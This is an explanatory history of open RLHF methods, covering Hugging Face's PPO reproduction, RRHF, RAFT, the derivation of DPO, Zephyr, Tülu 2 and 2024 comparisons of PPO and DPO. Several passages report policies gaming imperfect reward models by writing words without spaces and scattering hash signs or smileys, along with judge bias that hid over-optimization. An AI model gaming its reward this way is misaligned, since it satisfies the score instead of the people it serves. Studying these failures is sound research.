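Probably no one could have reproduced the summarization results with what OpenAI had released. Ziegler and colleagues had used their larger model for summarization and collected new labels throughout training, so that the reward model kept up with the policy's changing text. The public code supports neither the larger model nor label collection during training. Ziegler and colleagues had also found that summarization models trained on a fixed set of labels were often inaccurate, although fixed labels worked as well as ongoing collection for sentiment and descriptiveness.

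The copying was also partly a flaw, one that a successful reproduction would have repeated. Labelers preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, and OpenAI suspected that the labelers were using copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

### A second attempt at summarization

Five months later, Huang returned to summarization with a larger group. Hugging Face's *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 project on the same kind of Reddit posts, known as TL;DR after the abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") that introduces their summaries. The 2020 project was a better target, partly because its method started with supervised fine-tuning. In the 2019 experiments, starting from a fine-tuned model had reduced the share of whole sentences copied from Reddit posts from 71% to 6%. OpenAI had also released enough human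 comparisons to train a reward model, and a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to compare against.

The team used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size with four random seeds on machines with eight H100s, the successor to the A100. These were the main settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 116,722 |
| Human comparisons | 92,858 |
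| Summaries sampled in PPO | 1,000,000, or about 8.6 passes over the prompts |
| Batch size in PPO | 512 |
| Learning rate, all three stages | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 |
| λ in advantage estimation | 0.95 |

OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately at each stage. Using one rate throughout meant the method took much less compute to repeat, although that rate may not have been the best for each model. It was also less than half the 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ that OpenAI had used for summarization in 2019. This may explain how the team trained successfully with AdamW, a variant of Adam, in PyTorch, since a lower learning rate also makes the early updates smaller. None of the paper's 25 numbered details covers TensorFlow's version of Adam.

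### Teaching the policy to stop

Several of the new details concern the end-of-text token. Many programs also use it for padding, since models such as GPT-2 have no padding token. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so when the two share a token, it also ignores the real end of each summary. The model then never learns to stop, and during PPO it writes until it reaches the length limit. Hugging Face therefore recommends a separate padding token.

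The reward model is trained only on its score at the end-of-text token. It also outputs a score at every other token, but those scores are meaningless and nearly always negative. In one example, a summary scored −4.87 at its first token and 0.65 at its end. A program that reads the score one token too early gets a plausible number without any warning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also warns that answers cut off before the end receive unpredictable scores.

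The remedy is the "EOS trick", named after the end-of-sequence token. If a summary doesn't contain the token, the program replaces the reward model's score with −1. The team inferred this step from OpenAI's released model, whose summaries always ended properly, and from the fixed −1 in the 2019 code.

A score of −1 is a weak penalty for an unfinished summary here. The team shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but the largest reward model gave two of the 1-billion-parameter SFT model's summaries −3.4 and −4.0, so leaving them unfinished would have earned a higher score. The trained policies still learned to end their summaries, perhaps because supervised fine-tuning had already taught them to. Later programs use a stronger penalty. *Tulu 3* (2024) assigns −10, and Hugging Face's TRL library now subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any unfinished answer.

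If a post exceeded 512 tokens, the program removed its last paragraph instead of cutting the post off mid-sentence. This shortened one post from 519 tokens to 449.

### Reward models and the judge

To evaluate the policies, Hugging Face had GPT-3.5 compare their summaries with the human-written ones. The team also checked how often the reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 about which of two summaries was better:

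| Model size | Agreement with human labels | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The smallest reward model agreed with the GPT-3.5 judge less than half the time, although it did better than chance on the human labels. PPO at this size was therefore raising a score that often conflicted with the judge's preferences. Increasing the size from 1 to 2.8 billion parameters made a large difference, while a further increase to 6.9 billion made a small one.

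The validation pairs were harder than the training pairs because they compared summaries from a wider range of models, with 241 different pairings of models versus 47 in the training data. The 1-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy also varied between batches of labels. It was 50.8% on one batch and 77.1% on another.

The largest reward model was 76.5% accurate on pairs that labelers had marked with a confidence of 9 but 79.5% accurate on those marked 1, which puzzled the team. The most likely explanation is that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary at 1 to a strong preference for the other at 9, with the uncertain cases in the middle, rather than from unsure to sure. The rest of the data fits this, since accuracy was lowest at 4 and 6, at about 58%, and no results appear for 5.

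The team also trained DPO models on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three sizes, these models were less accurate than ordinary reward models when used to score the summaries in the validation pairs.

### Win rates and failed runs

The policies improved with size, as OpenAI's had. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones almost 80% of the time, and the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters both outperformed OpenAI's released model. Hugging Face describes this as the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results scaled with model size. *Implementing RLHF*, from Weights & Biases, describes an earlier open use of PPO on this task, in which CarperAI's trlX went through the same three stages on the same data.

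PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, so the team also compared summaries of similar length. The largest PPO model still won at every length, which greatly reduces the concern that PPO only makes text longer. Whitening the rewards made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but it made little difference when comparing summaries of equal length.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to write words without spaces between them. Yet both runs received a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.05, a divergence of 85 lowers the total reward by 4.25 points, so the reward model must have overrated this text by more than that. The same coefficient had kept PPO stable in MOSS-RLHF.

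If the team had trained a single 1-billion-parameter model with one seed, which was what most projects in 2023 could afford, it might have concluded either that PPO works at this size or that it doesn't, depending on the seed.

Larger models, better data and modern software probably all contributed to the second attempt's success. The 2019 code limited the first attempt to a model far smaller than the 1-billion-parameter one, which was already unreliable. Short summaries and an automatic judge also made it practical to repeat runs and inspect failures. The importance of the individual details is less clear, because the team tested the effect of only a few, such as reward whitening. The full list works, but some of its steps may be unnecessary.

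*Tulu 3* and *VinePPO* soon adopted details from Huang's work, and Hugging Face rebuilt TRL's PPO program around the 2024 paper. To check the new program, the company trained another 1-billion-parameter model from the published SFT and reward models. The program's documentation, *PPO Trainer*, reports that GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries in 64.7% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 33.0%. The 1-billion-parameter reward model was still good enough to train on, although it was barely competent when tested on human labels and disagreed with GPT-3.5 more often than not.

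## DPO, Zephyr and Tülu 2: the move to offline training

While some teams were still trying to get PPO to work properly, others looked for alternatives. RRHF and RAFT appeared in April 2023, and DPO followed in May. By the end of the year, DPO was the usual choice for open chat models.

### RRHF and RAFT

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, had tried PPO at Alibaba and found it "complex in coding and hyperparameter tuning", with four models to keep in memory. RRHF gathers several answers to each prompt before training begins. They can come from the model itself, from a dataset or from a stronger model such as ChatGPT. A reward model or a person ranks them, and training then makes the policy's own ranking agree:

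loss = Σ max(0, p_worse − p_better) − log π(best answer | x)

Here p is the policy's average log-probability per token for an answer, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the better answer has a p of −1.2 and the worse one −1.0, the pair adds 0.2 to the loss. Once the better answer has the higher p, the pair adds nothing. The last term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the top-ranked answer. The method took about 30 extra lines in an existing fine-tuning program, and only the policy has to be in memory during training.

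Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, starting from Alpaca 7B. The average reward rose from −1.18 to −1.03 with both PPO and RRHF, and to −0.96 when RRHF used a different sampling method. In 100 human comparisons, RRHF won 27, PPO won 25 and the rest were ties. The PPO baseline used trlX's settings for a different, 6-billion-parameter model, so a better-tuned PPO might have won.

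The RRHF paper also tested a version that sampled new answers from the policy during training. The reward rose sharply to 0.34, but the policy wrote friendly, empty replies that thanked the user and offered more help. Adding a KL penalty brought the reward back down to −0.86, still better than PPO or ordinary RRHF, but required a reference model and a penalty coefficient to tune. Training took about 30 hours instead of four to six. Some of the problems people blamed on PPO evidently arise with any method that keeps sampling new answers and scoring them with an imperfect reward model.

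*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), still samples new answers during training. They considered PPO "significantly less stable and less efficient" than supervised learning. Their method samples K answers to each prompt, fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeats the process with the improved model. This is close to the expert iteration that AlpacaFarm tested. Sampling, ranking and fine-tuning run separately, so only one model has to be loaded at a time.

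In the comparison between RAFT and PPO, PPO on LLaMA 7B ran out of memory on eight 48 GB A40 GPUs without LoRA, and even with LoRA, a 7-billion-parameter reward model did not fit. RAFT trained all the weights on the same machine and reached an average reward of 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO and 0.77 for the SFT model. RAFT took 5 to 7 hours, depending on K, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7.

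People compared the models' answers to 100 prompts. RAFT beat PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 by 66 to 14, but beat PPO with a coefficient of 0.05 by only 44 to 32, a gap that could be due to chance. RAFT's answers were also about a fifth longer than those of the first of these PPO models.

### What running PPO was like

The RAFT team also built LMFlow, a fine-tuning library, and one member wrote an account of their attempts to run PPO in Hugging Face's TRL. That account, reposted on the Chinese electronics site Elecfans as *RLHF实践中的框架使用与一些坑 (TRL, LMFlow)* (2023), is one of the most detailed records of an outside group's experience with PPO in the first half of 2023.

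The first problem was memory. Eight 40 GB A100s could not hold a 7-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, so the team used a 2.7-billion-parameter reward model, which was 69% accurate, compared with 80% for the larger one. The program then completed one pass over the data but crashed during the second. After a long search, the team traced the crash to a few long prompts. Dropping every prompt of more than 256 tokens fixed it but removed about a quarter of the data.

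The next problem was the KL penalty. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, the reward either hardly rose or rose for a while and then suddenly collapsed. The team set the penalty to zero, printed the KL divergence and saw it climb to 500 or 600 late in training. They settled on 0.001, the value Anthropic had used. Some answers were too short, so they set a minimum length. Almost half the KL estimates then turned negative, which the TRL documentation warns can happen.

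The policy then began to scatter hash signs through its answers, and the reward model failed to penalise them. The team gave such answers a low reward by hand, and the policy switched to repeating the smiley ":)". When they penalised that too, it switched to ";)". By then the problem was rare enough to tolerate.

A run with good settings took 8 to 12 hours, and one with a lower learning rate took more than a day. According to the account, RAFT was invented partly because PPO ran out of memory, was unstable and gave unpredictable results, while supervised fine-tuning had always worked.

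PPO did not cause all of this. RAFT's first run also had the hash-sign problem. Stray hash signs appeared in about 3% of answers at the start of the run and in half by the end, because the reward model failed to filter them out of the training set. The RAFT paper reports successful PPO runs with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.05, two of the values that had failed here. Those runs used a different reward model, which may explain the different results.

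### Deriving DPO

RRHF and RAFT replaced PPO with simpler methods that worked about as well in practice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) started from the objective PPO is meant to maximise and showed how to optimise it directly using preference pairs.

That objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a given prompt x, one policy maximises it:

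π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy can do better, rewrite the objective using π*:

average reward − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

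The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%, their rewards are 2 and 1, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17. Their sum, Z, is 3.65, so the best policy produces A 40% of the time and B 60%. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty and raises A to 65%.

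With a real language model nobody can compute Z, because it would mean adding up every text the model could write. PPO gets around this by sampling answers and improving the policy bit by bit. DPO turns the formula around instead and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The best policy for a reward therefore determines that reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. In the example with β = 1, the best policy's log-ratios are +0.70 for A and −0.30 for B. They differ by exactly 1, which is the difference between the two rewards.

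The last step puts this reward into the preference model from ordinary reward training, σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), known as the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of the score. This is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

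### One pair, worked through

Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the policy gives the preferred answer about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model does (a log-ratio of +1.0). It gives the rejected answer about 0.6 times the reference model's probability (a log-ratio of −0.5).

1. The implied rewards are 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 and 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05.
2. The margin between them is 0.15.
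3. σ(0.15) is 0.537, the implied probability that a person prefers the first answer.
4. The loss is −log 0.537, or about 0.62.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss on this pair is now modestly lower.

The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β σ(−margin). In this example, σ(−0.15) is 0.46. It would be 0.88 for a pair the policy ranks in the wrong order by 2 points, and 0.12 for a pair it ranks in the right order by 2 points, so training concentrates on the pairs the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

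### What disappears and what remains

DPO needs no separate reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. Removing sampling eliminates the slow generation phase and the bugs in which a temperature or minimum length distorts the KL penalty. DPO also doesn't need advantage estimates, clipping, reward whitening or code to place the score on the right token. By the 10-byte rule, a 7-billion-parameter policy and its reference model need 84 GB, half the 168 GB for PPO's four models.

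Rafailov and colleagues also used their framework to suggest why PPO is unstable. The term β log Z(x) acts as a baseline for each prompt. Leaving it out does not change the best policy, but it can make the gradient very noisy. PPO has to estimate such a baseline with its value model, which is hard to train. DPO does not need this estimate because the term cancels out of its loss.

DPO keeps the reference model and β, along with all the problems of the data. If the labels are noisy or favour long answers, the model learns those flaws directly, and there is no separate reward model to test or repair. Over-optimization also remains a problem, and Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether it had caused a slight decline late in one of their runs.

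A weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If they are −2.0 and −3.5 instead of +1.0 and −0.5, the margin is still 0.15 and the loss is still 0.62, although the preferred answer has become less probable than it was at the start. The lost probability may shift to answers that appear in no pair and so were never judged. PPO would sample such answers and score them.

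The proof does not rule this out, because it describes the optimum. A fixed set of pairs covers a tiny part of what a model can write. A few weeks earlier, Dong and colleagues had raised this objection to offline training in general, arguing that its success depends on how much of the best policy's behaviour the dataset covers. DPO also assumes that the pairs came from the reference model. If they came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which narrows the mismatch.

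### The DPO paper's comparison with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the first test, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The team had normalised PPO's rewards and tuned its settings for this test, so it was a serious baseline, but the task was very easy.

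The second task was summarising Reddit posts. Both methods started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model that CarperAI had fine-tuned. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. PPO's summaries got much worse at higher sampling temperatures, while DPO's declined less. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 responses. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which was better, and 54% when also asked to consider which was more concise.

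So DPO probably had a small lead over this PPO model. But PPO could probably do much better than 57%, since Hugging Face's later reproduction reached almost 80% with a slightly larger model, though with a different judge. DPO may have had room to improve too, because Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β.

On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the originals 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

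The third task, dialogue on Anthropic's data, had no working PPO baseline. The DPO team downloaded a PPO model from the trlX team but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a base Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well. The trlX team's PPO models later did well on similar data, so the failure is better evidence of a problem with the downloaded model than of a problem with PPO. It also suggests that in mid-2023 a research group could not easily find a good open PPO model for comparison.

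AlpacaFarm's simulated judges rated DPO level with PPO, which gave DPO some independent support. The evidence in 2023 showed that DPO could compete with the PPO that outsiders were able to run, but it could not show that DPO matched PPO at its best.

### From May to October

DPO did not take over immediately. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when the DPO paper came out, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models described as "aligned" had only been through SFT. Researchers then took until about the autumn to find data and settings with which DPO worked well.

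Hugging Face made DPO easy to try. Kashif Rasul contributed a DPO trainer to TRL, and the company published a guide to it in August 2023. The guide's example used the same Stack Exchange pairs on which StackLLaMA had run PPO, but the recipe was much shorter. According to its model card, *Stack-Llama-2*, the resulting model is Llama 2 7B fine-tuned with DPO to answer questions on programming, mathematics and physics. Comparing the two models does not show which algorithm is better, because the DPO model started from a newer and stronger base.

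People had to find the right learning rate for DPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the right values surprisingly low, and the successful models of that autumn used 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, mentions an Nvidia experiment in which DPO did slightly worse than PPO. It notes that the experiment used a comparatively high learning rate for DPO, 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 18 times the rate used for the autumn models. DPO had fewer settings than PPO, but a group could still get one of them badly wrong and blame the method.

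### Zephyr

Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B, the model that changed people's minds, in October 2023. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest open base model of its size, and used no human labels.

For SFT, the Zephyr team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they cut to about 200,000. Training on the full set had taught the model to capitalise words wrongly and to preface answers with remarks about having no personal experiences, even for questions such as how to clean a car. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models, all scored by GPT-4. They took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always choosing the worst would have made the pairs too easy to tell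 apart.

DPO ran for three passes over the data with β set to 0.1. Each experiment took two to four hours on 16 A100s. GPT-4 also judged the two main tests. In MT-Bench it scores answers to two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and in AlpacaEval it compares answers with Davinci003's.

| Model | Size | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
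| Xwin-LM | 7B | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70B | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| Xwin-LM | 70B | PPO | | 95.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on MT-Bench after a few hours of preference training. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Zephyr had a better base model than its rivals of the same size, and the best open model on AlpacaEval, Xwin-LM 70B, used PPO.

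The team's own tests with Mistral 7B are more useful for judging what DPO contributed:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The model had most of its AlpacaEval score before DPO began. One pass of DPO added 0.4 points, well within the standard error of 1.2, and two further passes brought the total gain to about 5. Training the model to imitate the good answers made it worse (third row), so the gain did not come just from seeing them. Without SFT, the model never learned the conversation format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

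The extra passes kept improving the model's test scores even though it had overfitted badly, ranking nearly all the training pairs correctly after just one pass. Tunstall and colleagues found this surprising. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had both labelled the data and judged the results, an arrangement that had hidden over-optimization in AlpacaFarm. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its output, and towards long answers, as the main limitation of their study. They also did not address safety, and when asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer.

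### Tülu 2

Whether the recipe would work on larger models was an open question until November, when the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Tülu 2. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes on 326,154 examples and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings. To their surprise, the same settings worked at every size, up to 70 billion parameters. These are the changes from SFT to DPO:

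| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | −0.03 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | +3.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
| ToxiGen (toxic answers, lower is better) | −6.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

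DPO made the models much better at the open-ended answers that GPT-4 judges and changed most other skills little. The exception is TydiQA, where the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Because of that drop, its overall average fell by 1.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that DPO helps "without degrading model capabilities". Ivison and colleagues blame the mostly English training data and suggest adding other languages.

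Answers also became longer, by 15% at the smallest size and 40% at the largest. These increases were small compared with Zephyr, whose answers were almost twice as long as those of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu model. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 2 with DPO scored 95.1% on AlpacaEval, just behind the PPO-trained Xwin-LM at 95.8%, and led it on MT-Bench by 7.89 to 7.53.

Ivison and colleagues found two problems in the shared data and tests. UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test the Zephyr paper had used, so they left that test out of their comparisons. AlpacaEval also did not fix which version of GPT-4 it used as a judge. When they fixed the version, Zephyr scored 86.3% instead of 90.6%, a difference nearly as large as the entire gain from DPO.

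### Was it PPO's difficulty that made people switch?

The obvious explanation is that PPO was too hard, so people switched to something easier, and the researchers' own accounts support this. Ivison and colleagues chose DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation" and wrote of avoiding PPO's engineering complexity. Tunstall and colleagues stressed that their method needed "no human annotation and no sampling". These statements are stronger evidence than similar ones in the RRHF, RAFT and DPO papers, where researchers were promoting their own new methods and had good reason to dwell on PPO's faults.

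But PPO's difficulty and DPO's availability don't fully explain the timing, because PPO was as hard in May 2023 as in October, and DPO was available from May. UltraFeedback, a workable learning rate and a better small base model all arrived in between. The data seems to have mattered a great deal. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* gives figures from later experiments with Llama 2 13B, in which DPO raised the average score by 1.3 points with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and by 2.9 with UltraFeedback. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same UltraFeedback data added another 1.2 points, less than the 1.6 DPO had gained from the change of dataset.

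Better data can explain why open preference training suddenly began to work, but not why people used DPO, because PPO can use AI-written labels just as well. Half of the Zephyr team's stated reason for choosing DPO is about data, since a PPO run on UltraFeedback would have needed no human annotation either. Xwin-LM combined AI feedback with PPO that autumn and topped AlpacaEval among open models.

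Cheap judging by GPT-4 is a limited explanation for the same reason. It let the Zephyr team compare models after one, two and three passes without paying labelers, and it probably rated the results higher than people would have. But PPO users could use it too, and AlpacaFarm had used simulated judges to pick its best PPO checkpoint months earlier.

PPO's difficulty does matter when a team has to try again, but the compute for a single successful run was not the problem. Zephyr's experiments took 32 to 64 GPU-hours each, compared with 64 to 96 for the LMFlow team's PPO runs and fewer than 16 for AlpacaFarm's best PPO model. At the largest scale, DPO also needed a lot of compute. Tülu 2's 70-billion-parameter model trained for about a week on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips, which the company provided.

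The PPO and DPO projects differed in how many runs failed before one succeeded, and in whether others could reuse the settings that finally worked. AlpacaFarm's KL coefficient changed tenfold when the labels changed, and the LMFlow team worked through memory crashes, collapsing rewards and problems with two kinds of smiley. Zephyr's settings worked when the Tülu team applied them to a different base model at three sizes. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, written that November, criticized even the large laboratories for relying on trial and error rather than clear recipes and for keeping most of what they learned to themselves, whereas Zephyr's recipe was clear and public.

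PPO's difficulties most likely explain the choice of method, while the new data most likely explains much of the timing and the size of the gains. Settling the question would have required running both PPO and DPO on UltraFeedback in the autumn of 2023 with equal effort spent on each, and nobody did this. Ivison and colleagues listed a comparison with PPO at scale as future work, and several of them carried one out the following year in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

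Some researchers who switched to DPO also continued to work on PPO. Shengyi Huang and Leandro von Werra co-wrote the Zephyr paper and, in the same month, published their line-by-line reproduction of OpenAI's PPO code. A year later, the Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* kept the DPO stage for models of up to 405 billion parameters and added a reinforcement learning stage after it.

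## Later head-to-head tests of PPO and its alternatives

Three groups compared PPO with its alternatives more thoroughly in 2024. One found PPO slightly better than DPO, another found it far better, and a third found it worse than a much simpler form of reinforcement learning. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups set up PPO and which tasks they tested.

### The same data for PPO and DPO

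Members of the Tülu 2 team released the follow-up, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, in June 2024. Every run started from the SFT checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model. The team scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories, including reasoning, programming and safety, and averaged the category scores.

They first kept the algorithm fixed and ran DPO on 14 preference datasets. These are some of the results:

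| Preference data | Source of labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | people | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | people | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Stack Exchange | votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

Chatbot Arena's low score comes mostly from safety, where the model's score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. UltraFeedback's advantage seems to come from its labels. GPT-4 had rated each answer on several qualities separately, and the team used the average of those ratings to pair answers. The quality of the answers mattered little. In a smaller test, the average score was 57.3 with pairs written only by the strongest models and 57.5 with pairs written only by the weakest.

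The team then ran both algorithms on five of the datasets, with no more than 60,908 pairs from each:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest advantages were in programming (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Switching the data from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback had a larger effect, raising the average by 3.2 points with DPO and 4.3 with PPO.

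Most open projects in early 2023 had HH-RLHF and Stack Exchange to train on. On those two datasets, a careful PPO program improved on the Tülu 2 SFT model by only 1.1 and 0.5 points, respectively. A 2023 team with flawless code might have seen so little improvement that it suspected a bug. But the SFT models of early 2023 were weaker than Tülu 2, which left PPO more room for improvement, and trlX and MOSS-RLHF reported clear wins on HH-RLHF.

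A better reward model improved PPO less than expected. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 73.6 and the best-of-16 average from 56.9 to 61.1. After PPO, the average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score to 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged slightly lower, at 61.6.

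Because PPO needs only prompts, a team can also use it to train a particular skill. With the large reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. With the small UltraFeedback reward model, mathematics prompts worked less well than UltraFeedback's own, probably because that model had not trained on anything like them. Adding mathematics and programming prompts to the general set did not improve the overall average.

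PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average but took much longer to train. A PPO run took about three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, after some 10 hours of reward model training, whereas DPO took nine hours. Generating answers took up more than 95% of PPO's running time. Generating answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut a run from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1, which removed nearly all of PPO's lead over DPO.

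At first the larger batches had also made training very unstable. By the time the program reached the last answers in a batch, the policy had changed, and the value model was learning too slowly to give reliable advantages. The team fixed this by recomputing the probabilities and value predictions just before each update.

Training for more than one pass over the prompts brought no improvement, and some of the longer runs collapsed. In one three-pass run, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, while scores on a test of following precise instructions peaked after half a pass and GSM8K scores peaked after one. GPT-4 had both supplied the preference labels and judged AlpacaEval, so the AlpacaEval score did not reveal the decline, the same problem that AlpacaFarm had found a year earlier.

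### The settings that rescued PPO on code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a much larger gap in PPO's favour. They built their PPO program on DeepSpeed-Chat, so their experiments give some idea of what a 2023 user could have got out of that code with better settings. They started with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another:

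| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The dialogue policy was Llama 2 7B, and an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training scored it. The other two columns show the share of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved within 5 attempts (APPS) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContests).

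Plain PPO achieved nearly the full gain on the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset, but the same program cut the SFT model's score by more than half on APPS. A team that tested its code only on HH-RLHF would have had no reason to suspect the settings.

The reward may explain why programming was so much more sensitive. A program earned 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise, so unnormalized advantages could be very large. Successes can also be rare. If 2% of attempts succeed, a batch of 64 contains about one correct program on average, and 27% of batches contain none. A batch of 512, the default in the main experiments, contains about ten.

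The third change lets the reference model follow the policy slowly:

new reference weights = d × old reference weights + (1 − d) × policy weights

where d is a number close to 1. The KL penalty then slows the policy down without tying it to the SFT model for good. This seems to go against MOSS-RLHF, where a penalty against a fixed reference model had prevented collapse. But a policy that drifts a long way cannot fool a set of program tests as easily as it can fool a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On dialogue, where the reward was a learned score, the moving reference added only 0.002.

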